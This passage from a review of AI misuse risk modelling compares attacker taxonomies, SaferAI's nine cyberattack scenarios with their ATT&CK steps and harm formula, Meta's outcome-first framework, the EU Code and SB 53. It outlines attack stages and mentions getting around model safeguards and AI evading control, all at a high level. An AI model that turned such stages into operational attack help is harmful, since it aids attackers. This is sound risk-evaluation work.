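Zhang checks the taxonomy against the 13 ending conditions of Nickerson and colleagues' method and finds that it meets them all. Some of these judgments are generous. Zhang uses a literature review instead of a representative sample of attackers, and fills the tiers with types of attacker that are plausible but not necessarily real.

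Zhang considers the taxonomy comprehensive partly because it can classify every attacker in the twelve policies. That test is easy to pass when some of the policies say only "terrorists" or "well-resourced", since such labels would fit almost anywhere.

The check doesn't test whether two people would give the same attacker the same codes, and Zhang's examples suggest they might not. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone and has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. That experience fits the first tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang puts the researcher in the second, which is for attackers who run their own models. The other is a criminal group of five with "intermediate" AI skills, which is the name of the second tier, but Zhang puts the group in the third. The group also rents its infrastructure, but Zhang gives it the code for attackers who own and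 control theirs.

An evaluator following the researcher's description would leave the provider's safeguards on, but one following the code would switch them off. Errors like these are easy to fix, and the written codes at least make them visible, whereas a phrase such as "moderately capable" would have hidden them.

Zhang uses the two examples to show how a profile should shape a test. The researcher already knows microbiology, so a quiz on the subject would reveal little. Zhang suggests recruiting people with expertise and testing whether the model helps them plan. The criminals know less about their target and are in a hurry, so the test for this profile should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target over several sessions.

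### A rich attacker with no skill

The two schemes differ most over an attacker who is strong in some resources and weak in others. Suppose a businessman wants to cripple a hospital's computer network. He has $5 million and a year to do it, but he works alone, knows nothing about hacking, and knows nothing about AI beyond how to use a chatbot.

His money and time put him in OC4, but his skill barely reaches OC1. RAND tells readers to pick the level that fits best and adapt it. That works well enough for a company deciding how much security to buy, because when in doubt it can assume the higher level and spend more. An evaluator has no such safe choice. A test for OC1 would give a novice $1,000 and miss the effect of his much larger budget. A test for OC4 would assemble a hundred professionals with the resources of a state, and the evaluator would learn little about him from it. Magic's undergraduate,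 one person with the time and budget of a crime syndicate, is a milder case of the same problem.

Zhang's scheme puts the businessman in the lowest tier for skill, knowledge, organisation and infrastructure, the fourth of five tiers for money, and the highest for time. The evaluator would recruit novices, give them an ordinary chat interface and a very large computing budget, and let them work for as long as the project allowed.

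The budget could matter a lot. Zhang cites 2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could use more tokens. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text, so a rich novice can buy more of them without becoming more skilled. Zhang concludes that earlier evaluations with small budgets underestimated what attackers could do with AI.

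Evaluators face a similar question when they decide how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within five attempts and about an 87% chance within 100. Either figure might be the right one to report, depending on how many attempts the attacker can make and whether they can recognise the one that worked, which a novice may well be unable to do.

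The businessman could also hire people. His money would cover the budget of an OC3 operation five times over. If he found ten professional hackers willing to work for him, he would move up in skill, knowledge and organisation. Zhang includes personnel among the things money can buy, but a profile doesn't record whether the attacker has hired them yet, so the evaluator still has to decide whether to test him before or after he hires anyone. No attribute records whether he knows where to find criminals, or whether they would disappear with his money.

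This detail produces many more possible profiles than RAND's five levels. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 combinations, and even two tiers per attribute would give 64. Zhang lets evaluators specify ranges, such as any time horizon up to a month, and proposes a public registry of the tiers that existing tests have covered. But neither gives a developer who can afford only three tests a way to choose them.

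Because RAND's levels are ordered, a developer whose security stops OC4 can assume that it also stops OC1 to OC3. With six-attribute profiles, the developer can make the same inference about two attackers only if the one it stops is at least as strong as the other in all six attributes. The businessman has more money than the graduate researcher, but the researcher has more knowledge, so security that stops one may not stop the other.

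When one attacker is stronger than the rest in every respect, evaluators can test that attacker alone and assume the rest are covered, but only if they are measuring the chance that an attack succeeds. The assumption can fail for uplift, because an expert may succeed more often than a novice both with and without the model and still gain less from it.

### The defender in the test

All six of Zhang's attributes describe the attacker. The defender appears only in the test environment, which Zhang asks evaluators to describe and match to a tier of the attacker's infrastructure. But the defender affects the result as much as the attacker does. RAND, for example, assumes in its scores that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security, and the scores would be lower against a better-protected company.

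Some attacks work mainly because of human and organisational failures on the defender's side. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of know-how, the experts rated several such vectors as feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and leaks by former employees.

Unusually, the same study had twenty specialists judge both whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The researchers turned the answers into five-point scores and compared them to find security levels that were too weak or too strong for their attackers. This makes matching security levels to attackers less arbitrary, but both scores are opinions, and nobody attacked a real system to check them.

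Tests on simulated networks could provide firmer evidence, as long as evaluators say how the network is defended. Defences can include security products that block known attacks and active defenders, which are people or automated systems that watch for intruders, investigate alerts and shut intruders out. If there are no active defenders, a failed attempt uses up only the attacker's time and tokens, so more attempts can only help, but active defenders have another chance to catch the attacker each time an attempt fails.

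Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a network takes 30 steps and that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an AI agent each time it acts. An agent that never makes a mistake would get through about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). An agent that needs three tries for each step would take 90 actions and get through about 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰). In a test on an undefended network, both agents would finish every time and get the same score.

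This also limits what evaluators can conclude from the UK AI Security Institute's finding about tokens. If the extra tokens improve the agent's planning, they should help against a defended network too, but if they mostly allow more attempts, some of the advantage could disappear when defenders are watching. To tell which, evaluators would have to run the same attack with and without defenders and record how far the agent got and how often it triggered an alert.

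RAND's security levels can't fill this gap because they describe how well an AI developer protects its own weights. Even if the developer meets SL5, the hospital in the businessman's plan may have one overworked technician and no one on duty at night.

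## Choosing nine cyberattack scenarios from actors, targets and attack types

RAND's levels describe only the attacker. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a team led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combined them with lists of targets and attack types to choose nine cyberattack scenarios. The team estimated how much damage each does in a year, with and without AI. They measured all harm in US dollars, although they acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological or physical harm, including death.

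### From five dimensions to three

The team began with five dimensions, which were the actor, the target, the vector (the type of attack), the attacker's intent and the target's level of defence. They kept the first three, reasoning that the target determines the defences and that the actor and vector together determine the intent. Keeping intent and defence, even with only three values each, would have multiplied the number of combinations by nine.

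The reasoning doesn't hold up well for defence. Murray and colleagues modelled two of the attacks twice, against a small target and a large one, to find out whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger, better-protected victims. The two ransomware scenarios have the same actor, target group and vector, but the targets differ in both size and security. On a US scale of security maturity, the small company is mostly at level 1 and the large one mostly at level 2. This makes defence a fourth dimension, labelled as size. Because size and defence rise together in both pairs, a comparison within a pair can't separate the effect of stronger defences from the effect of a more valuable target.

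Intent doesn't always follow from the actor and vector either. In one scenario, a crime syndicate floods a company's servers with traffic, and may or may not demand a ransom to stop. In another, thieves steal data for extortion, but their possible targets include small government agencies "in cases of hacktivism", where the motive would be political. Intent affects how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, and the estimates depend on both. For most of the nine scenarios, though, intent is fairly safe to infer, as with invoice fraud, which is rarely political.

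### Counting the combinations

For actors, the team used OC1 to OC5. For targets, they took official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors and sorted the sectors into four groups:

- financially attractive and data-rich targets (finance, healthcare, commercial facilities, information technology)
- espionage and state-interest targets (the defence industry, government facilities, communications)
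- critical infrastructure that relies heavily on control systems (energy, water, chemicals, critical manufacturing)
- logistics and national mobility (transport, emergency services)

Private individuals are in none of these groups, so a romance scam would have no place in the grid.

For vectors, they started from the seven attack categories that Rodriguez and colleagues had used, but found that these didn't describe whole attacks. Phishing, for example, may get an attacker into an inbox, but the attacker still has to do something there to cause a loss. With help from cybersecurity experts, the team described complete attacks instead, naming six types: social engineering, ransomware, business email compromise (taking over or imitating a work email account to divert payments), exploiting a public-facing application, data breaches and sabotage of industrial control systems.

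Five actor levels, four target groups and six vectors give 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 combinations. This count is illustrative, because the team offered the six vectors as examples. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the number as 560, which would fit five actor levels, seven attack categories and 16 separate sectors.

The grid of 120 cells is useful for generating ideas, but it can't measure how much the nine scenarios cover. Each small-and-large pair shares a cell, and two scenarios use vectors outside the six, so the scenarios don't fill nine separate cells. The vectors also break Nickerson and colleagues' rule against overlapping categories, since invoice fraud is both social engineering and business email compromise.

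### Four filters

The team combined actors with targets, added vectors, and then used four principles to narrow the list.

- **Historical prevalence:** They favoured attacks that have been common, such as ransomware against companies.
- **Realism:** They removed attacks that the actor could not carry out, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift:** They kept a scenario only if they expected AI to make success more likely, increase the number of attacks or bring better-defended targets within reach.
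- **Removal of duplicates:** They dropped scenarios that closely resembled others.

Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds. Murray and colleagues give examples of what the filters removed but no full list, so outsiders can't check the borderline cases.

Realism and expected uplift conflict as criteria for choosing scenarios. An attack by hobbyists on a power grid is unrealistic because they lack the skill, but AI might supply that skill. Evaluators who judge realism by what attackers can do without AI will therefore exclude the cases in which AI could make the most difference. To guard against this, the companion paper includes the question of which previously impossible attacks AI might make possible, for instance by letting an attacker wear down a defence through many attempts. The four filters in the cyber study omit that question, though the pairs address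 a milder version of it.

| | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Small and medium-sized companies, regional banks | Phishing, then changing the payment details on a genuine invoice |
| 2 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Buying stolen passwords, taking data and threatening to publish it |
| 3 | OC2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing to install software that steals passwords, which the attacker then sells |
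| 4 | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Flooding servers with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
| 5 | OC3 | A company with revenue of $10–50 million | Ransomware and data theft through a flaw in a web application |
| 6 | OC3 | A company with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | The same as 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | A regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers | Crossing from the office network to the control systems and causing outages |
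| 8 | OC4 | An electricity company with 7–9 million customers in several states | The same as 7, on a larger scale |
| 9 | OC5 | A large aerospace and weapons contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

Six of the nine targets are in the financially attractive group and none is in logistics, so an evaluator who used only this list would not test for an attack on an ambulance dispatch system.

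The team gave historical examples for every scenario, but these aren't always precedents for the whole attack. Two court cases closely match the invoice fraud, including one in which a California couple diverted $2.8 million. For the attack on the large electricity company, the team combined precedents for separate steps. They cited a 2025 flaw in a network security product for getting in, a 2017 campaign for crossing into control systems, malware found in Ukraine in 2022 for the sabotage, and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline intrusion for abuse of remote access. This is a practical way to study an attack with no complete precedent, as long as its steps have precedents, but it doesn't show whether one group could carry out all the steps in sequence.

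### Attack steps from ATT&CK

The team took the steps of each attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, a matrix with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath. Some techniques have sub-techniques. The main matrix, for company networks, had 14 tactics when the team used it.

In the first two tactics, the attacker prepares by researching the target (reconnaissance) and acquiring tools and accounts (resource development). The attacker then gets in (initial access), runs malicious code (execution), maintains access (persistence) and gains greater permissions (privilege escalation). Inside the network, the attacker avoids detection (defense evasion), steals passwords (credential access), maps the system (discovery) and reaches other machines (lateral movement). The last four tactics are gathering data (collection), directing the compromised machines from outside (command and control),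 taking the data out (exfiltration) and disrupting or destroying systems (impact).

In April 2026, MITRE replaced defense evasion with two tactics, stealth and defense impairment, so anyone who updates the nine scenarios will have to decide what to do with the old estimates for evasion. The change brought the total to 15 tactics, with 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. MITRE keeps separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems, each with 12 tactics.

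Real attackers skip tactics, repeat them and change their order. Murray and colleagues included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would end the attack. They sometimes gave reconnaissance and resource development a 100% chance of success, because an attacker who fails at either never launches the attack. Such failures reduce the number of attempted attacks, and the quality of preparation affects the chances of success at later steps.

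The team split a tactic into techniques when AI might help with some more than others, and specified how the techniques combine. An attacker may need all of them to work, may be able to try them all and need only one to work, or may have to choose one. Suppose two independent techniques have a 30% and a 40% chance of success. An attacker who can try both has a 0.3 + 0.4 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 58% chance that at least one works, while an attacker who has to choose one has at most a 40% chance.

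### Why the team rejected attack trees

The team also considered attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 1999. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it, and each branch divides into the steps it requires. If the goal is to encrypt a company's files, for example, stealing a password and exploiting a software flaw would be separate branches. A tree can show that blocking one route leaves another open.

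To build a full tree, however, the team would have had to pick a specific network to represent all companies of a certain kind, and AI may help much more on some networks than on others. Data on specific network setups is sparse. A full tree could also need more estimates than experts could realistically provide, especially since the chance of success at each step depends on what happened before it.

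With ATT&CK, each scenario has at most 14 steps, but the experts have more to consider in each estimate. A large intrusion may involve lateral movement many times, by different routes, and each success can make the next one easier. The experts must account for all of this in a single probability, which the team acknowledges may make the estimates worse. However, the companion paper points out that when modellers split a step into specific routes, they inevitably miss some that real attackers could take, and an expert who judges the step as a whole may have allowed for those.

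### From steps to dollars

The team multiplied four factors to estimate the expected harm from each scenario in a year:

H = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × D

Here N is the number of actors, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each pᵢ is the probability of succeeding at step i, given success at the previous step. The table shows an example calculation for a ransomware attack, using invented numbers.

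| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Initial access | 30% | 45% |
| Execution | 80% | 80% |
| Privilege escalation | 50% | 50% |
| Lateral movement | 50% | 50% |
| Impact | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Successful attacks per year | 96 | 216 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
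| Expected harm per year | $48 million | $108 million |

In this example, AI raises three of the inputs by 20%, 25% and 50%, which more than doubles the expected harm. Murray and colleagues call the growth in the number of attempts "volume uplift" and the growth in the chance of success "efficacy uplift". Each is a factor of 1.5 here. Errors also multiply, so if all five step probabilities were too high by a fifth, the result would be about two and a half times too high.

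These calculations hold fixed two factors that matter for misuse. The team assumed that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around a closed model's safeguards or by altering an open model. The team also left out any new defences that companies might adopt in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, and the team notes that the formula could include another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

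### Where the estimates came from

To estimate the harm without AI, the team used police and government reports, security companies' figures and case studies, and had an expert review each scenario. The companion paper says the team checked this review by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he was reading carefully, but the test covered only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to catch than an honest estimate that is somewhat off.

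No data existed on what AI adds, so the team asked experts to infer it from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench is based on real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts estimated how likely a group would be to succeed at a given step of an attack if the hardest task its AI system could solve was a particular benchmark task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

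Nine of the 43 experts the team invited agreed to take part. They covered only the ransomware attack on a smaller company, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, since the LockBit gang had asked recruits for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to work independently with old, publicly available ransomware code, and no hacking benchmark could show which group was right.

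For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five professional personas and asking each for estimates. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low, though nobody knows whether the humans' estimates were right.

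### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

According to these estimates, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. That system is probably the better guide to late-2026 systems. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

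The count of seven is little evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team had already excluded attacks in which they expected negligible uplift. The evidence for the largest increase, in the phishing scenario, is also weak. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, and the estimates came from simulated experts, who reasoned that AI helps criminals research their victims and write personalised emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had questioned whether the difficulty of writing emails ever limited phishing.

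In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against a large company, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The fall also has a statistical cause. For quantities, the team calculated the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 4 to 76. The mean is (4 + 4 × 10 + 76)/6 = 20. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the mean drops to 10, which halves the expected harm. Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

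The results for larger targets differed between the pairs. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. For electricity companies, more capable AI drew relatively more attackers to the large target, but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions and considers the results more useful for comparing risks and judging the direction of change. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree. For example, a reader who thinks recruitment limits ransomware gangs can change the number of actors without changing the other estimates.

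### How much the method depends on the past

The method relies on records of past attacks at every stage. The vectors began as categories from real incidents, historical prevalence helped determine which combinations remained, and the steps came from ATT&CK's record of observed attacks. The estimates of harm without AI also use past data.

That data has to come from a time when AI gave attackers little help. Most of the team's statistics covered the previous two or three years. To show that AI was still weak then, they point out that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. This is reasonable evidence for attacks that require advanced hacking but not for phishing, because language models could already write convincing emails. If criminals were using the models for phishing, the figures "without AI" already include some of the effect the team wanted to measure.

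More recent data would make this problem worse, but older data goes out of date for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p, for instance, used to encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. Records from any period are also incomplete, because victims often keep quiet and attackers seldom publicise their failures, which analysts need to know about to estimate a probability of success.

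The formula doesn't work for an attack that has never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers sabotaging a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of actors and the number of attempts are both zero, so any percentage increase would still give zero. Analysts would have to choose absolute numbers for the world with AI instead. Murray and colleagues treat kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet as a separate problem, and say that modelling them would take a different approach.

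The grid does include the unskilled hackers at the uranium plant, because it crosses every actor with every target and vector, whether or not the combination has ever occurred. The filters for prevalence and realism then remove most of the unprecedented combinations. An evaluator looking for new threats could instead set aside the combinations with a long history and ask what prevents each of the others. If the obstacle is a lack of skill that AI could supply, the combination deserves a test, even though the formula can't assign it a value.

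## Working backwards from catastrophic outcomes: company frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Murray and colleagues started their scenarios with an actor and a target, then worked forwards to an attack and a sum in dollars. Some AI developers work backwards. They name an outcome they consider intolerable, list scenarios that could produce it, identify the steps AI would make easier, and test their models on those steps.

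Meta's safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, follows this order throughout. Version 2.0, from April 2026, covers catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control concerns AI that people can no longer direct or shut down, so it mostly falls outside misuse. Meta starts with outcomes because it expects them to change less than its models' capabilities.

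### Meta's outcomes and scenarios

An outcome must meet four criteria to enter the framework. It must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. It must be catastrophic. It must be "net new", meaning that it could not be achieved today at that scale, by that actor or at that cost without general-purpose AI. And its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes extreme risks in similar terms but has no clear equivalent of "net new".

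Murray and colleagues' first filter favoured attacks that had been common, whereas Meta looks for harm that nobody can yet cause on the stated terms. Whether a harm qualifies depends heavily on those terms. Scam centres already steal very large sums, so fraud is "net new" only if AI makes it much cheaper to commit or much larger in scale.

Meta has six outcomes for misuse, with eight scenarios between them. Three outcomes concern chemical and biological weapons and differ in the attacker's skill and the weapon's impact. The other three concern computers:

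| Outcome | Scenario | An ability that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: cheaper or easier attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | AI helps attackers break into an organisation with typical security for its kind, for much less money or time than they need now | Running a whole intrusion without setting off alarms |
| Cyber 2: the same harm through unknown flaws in popular software | AI finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
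| Cyber 3: the same harm through fraud, extortion and scams | AI automates work such as choosing victims, grooming them and moving the money | Running tens of thousands of fake accounts; laundering money |

The romance scam, which falls under Cyber 3, shows an advantage of starting from the loss. An evaluator who started from what chatbots do well might test only the conversation, but Meta's scenario also covers moving the money.

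### How a scenario becomes a test

Meta looks for new outcomes and scenarios in periodic workshops with experts, including outsiders where relevant and government officials for some types of risk. If a workshop identifies a new outcome or scenario, Meta's rule, as in version 1.1, is to design new assessments for it. Meta now also promises to include risks that emerge from literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses, provided they meet the four criteria. The framework doesn't specify how often the workshops take place, who picks the experts, or how many of them have to take a scenario seriously before Meta adopts it.

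For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, testing begins with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences. Meta gives the model ten attempts at each puzzle. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta can rate it "moderate or lower" and stop testing. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would reach 75% with a success rate of about 13% per attempt (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), so models should go on to further testing well before they can hack reliably.

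Meta provisionally rates a model as high risk if it reaches 75% in any category, and holds back deployment until more realistic tests have been run. For Cyber 1, one result that would confirm the rating is that the model completely breaks into a realistic corporate network within ten attempts, without triggering the standard defences. This test therefore includes a defender, at least in the form of security products.

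The framework gives no such figures for Cyber 3. Meta plans to study how fraud works at the time, identify the largest bottlenecks and then set a threshold for each. This suits a crime that changes quickly, but it means outsiders can't tell in advance what result would count as dangerous.

In the first version of Meta's framework, a high rating meant "do not release", but Meta can now deploy a model rated high if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Meta also made the rating easier to reach. Previously a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, wording that the Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* criticised for narrowing the thresholds. Now it need only "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor. The new rules have already affected a release. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates that model high before safeguards,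 except for loss of control, and moderate or lower after them, and Meta released it.

### Finding the worst cases

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), based on discussions among the Forum's member companies, suggests starting with the most severe outcomes. It suggests identifying these through past catastrophes, surveys and consultations with specialists, and workshops that bring together AI researchers and security experts. Its historical examples are the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

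A scenario with no precedent can still lead to an outcome that has one. NotPetya showed how much damage self-spreading malware can do. Western governments blamed the Russian military for it, so it is not evidence that amateurs could do the same. But an evaluator can start from that outcome and ask what would stop an amateur from causing it. The Forum advises developers to look for such bottlenecks at every stage of an attack and to concentrate their safeguards there.

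Most of the Forum's members nevertheless define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do rather than by the harm that might follow. The Forum acknowledges that thresholds based on outcomes are more directly linked to real harm, but warns that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

Meta's own outcomes have also changed more than its argument for the method would suggest. The Forum's report, published two months before version 2.0, quotes the earlier wording of Cyber 1, which described a capability: automated compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection, such as fully patched software. The new wording specifies casualties and financial loss, and requires only that the target have typical security. The revision probably improves the framework, since weakly protected organisations can also suffer serious attacks, but Meta's log of its main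 changes doesn't mention it.

### What the EU and California require

Companies choose which catastrophic outcomes their voluntary policies cover, but legislators have begun to specify some. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them a way to show they comply. Although signing the code is voluntary, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests its safety and security chapter may influence practice outside Europe.

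Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of large populations. They must also follow a structured process to identify others. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they compile a list from broad categories, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, with examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. This process covers much more than Meta's three domains. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that they must consider what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what tools it can use.

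Signatories develop scenarios for each risk they identify, then use those scenarios to model the risk. The Code lets developers decide how many scenarios to develop and how detailed to make them. It calls for modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", unless the developer can conclusively rule out systemic risk with a simpler method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that specialists disagree about what it is. Existing practice offers some guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes how Anthropic maps actors, attack routes and harms to decide whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability, then maps threats again when it designs safeguards for deployment.

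California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

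Suppose a gang uses AI to take $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, $1.2 billion in all. Whether this meets California's definition depends on whether the 60,000 thefts count as a single incident and on how closely the gang supervises the AI. If the gang directs every conversation, the fraud may fall outside the definition no matter how much the gang steals. Meta's Cyber 3 covers the gang in either case, but Meta doesn't say how large a "significant" loss is. The EU Code doesn't give a figure either, and a signatory would have to decide whether the fraud counted as harmful manipulation or as some other systemic risk.

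SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe any scenarios or tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can therefore lower its risk of a fine by committing to less in its framework.

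### How well companies look for risks

The same assessment, published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers gave each of the 780 scores as a percentage, with supporting quotations and reasons. For risk identification, they looked at whether a company classifies known risks, searches for unknown ones and models how a risk could turn into harm.

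The median score for risk identification was 16%, slightly below the overall median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 47% for risk identification. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than its framework promises, or less. They also involve subjective judgement and depend on a demanding benchmark, which the researchers adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the proposal they based the criteria on. The benchmark may explain some of the low marks for quantitative analysis, since those industries have decades of data. It explains less well the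 near-zero scores on unknown risks, because a company can promise an open-ended search without an accident record. Meta published version 2.0 of its framework after the assessment, but its workshop rule predates that version.

### What starting from the outcome leaves out

The outcome-first method is attractive mainly because it works without a record of the attack in question. It also produces a list short enough to use. A developer could choose much more easily among Meta's eight misuse scenarios than among Zhang's thousands of attacker profiles. It makes sense to test a scenario that could kill thousands of people before testing a common nuisance.

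But the list can include only outcomes that somebody has thought of. Meta acknowledges there may be "unknown unknowns", and in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) it says it monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. Monitoring may reveal misuse that the workshops missed, though not misuse of models that Meta releases for download.

Meta's plausibility criterion excludes some outcomes that people have already imagined. For example, the framework describes attacks with swarms of commercial drones but keeps them outside its thresholds because Meta considers the evaluation methods too immature. A company can't apply a threshold it can't measure, but an attack that is hard to simulate may still be likely, so a list built this way will partly reflect which tests are available.

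Severity cut-offs can also miss large losses spread across many incidents. If AI enabled 2,000 additional ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, yet no single attack would come near California's threshold. Murray and colleagues' formula would count all of them. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to define uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes, which may be adequate, but its framework's scenarios and thresholds don't apply to those harms.

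Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta has overlooked a route to one of its outcomes, or whether its tests match the steps it considers hardest. Meta publishes each scenario in a few sentences and withholds the full list of steps and the abilities they require while it works out how to balance transparency with security. The security concern is strongest for biological weapons, since a detailed account of what stops attackers, and of where AI could help, might guide them. It is weaker for fraud, whose methods police and banks already describe in public, and Meta describes the abilities involved much more fully for fraud than for biology.

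Confidential review could solve part of this problem. Signatories to the EU Code send their frameworks to the AI Office. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand information and access to models, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Officials could use those powers to compare a company's full scenarios with its tests, and ask independent specialists which outcomes are missing.

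## Deriving hazards from the properties of AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for listing an AI system's properties and working out what harm each could lead to. Evaluators who start from catastrophic outcomes instead can only look for routes to outcomes that somebody has already thought of. The framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to break possible accidents into steps and estimate how likely they are. It covers accidents as well as misuse, and takes the form of a spreadsheet workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

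Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth in the framework, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### Four categories of properties

Wisakanto and colleagues start from what any AI system needs in order to perceive its environment, process information, act and have an effect. They compare this to the search for basic building blocks in physics, and arrive at four categories intended not to depend on any particular technology.

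| Category | What assessors ask | Examples that matter for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What can the system do? | Reasoning, using software tools, "psychosocial navigation" (roughly, handling people's feelings and relationships) |
| Domain knowledge | What does it know that could enable harm? | Software, critical infrastructure, life sciences |
| Affordances | What do its setup and surroundings let it do? | Access to tools, release process, speed and scale |
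| Impact domains | Who or what could suffer? | Individuals' finances, public infrastructure, ecosystems |

The categories divide into ten groups, and the groups into about 60 "aspects", such as psychosocial navigation. The aspects contain clusters of related hazards, which contain individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim to be comprehensive only down to the level of aspects. The hazards in the workbook are examples, and assessors have to add others that suit the system they are examining.

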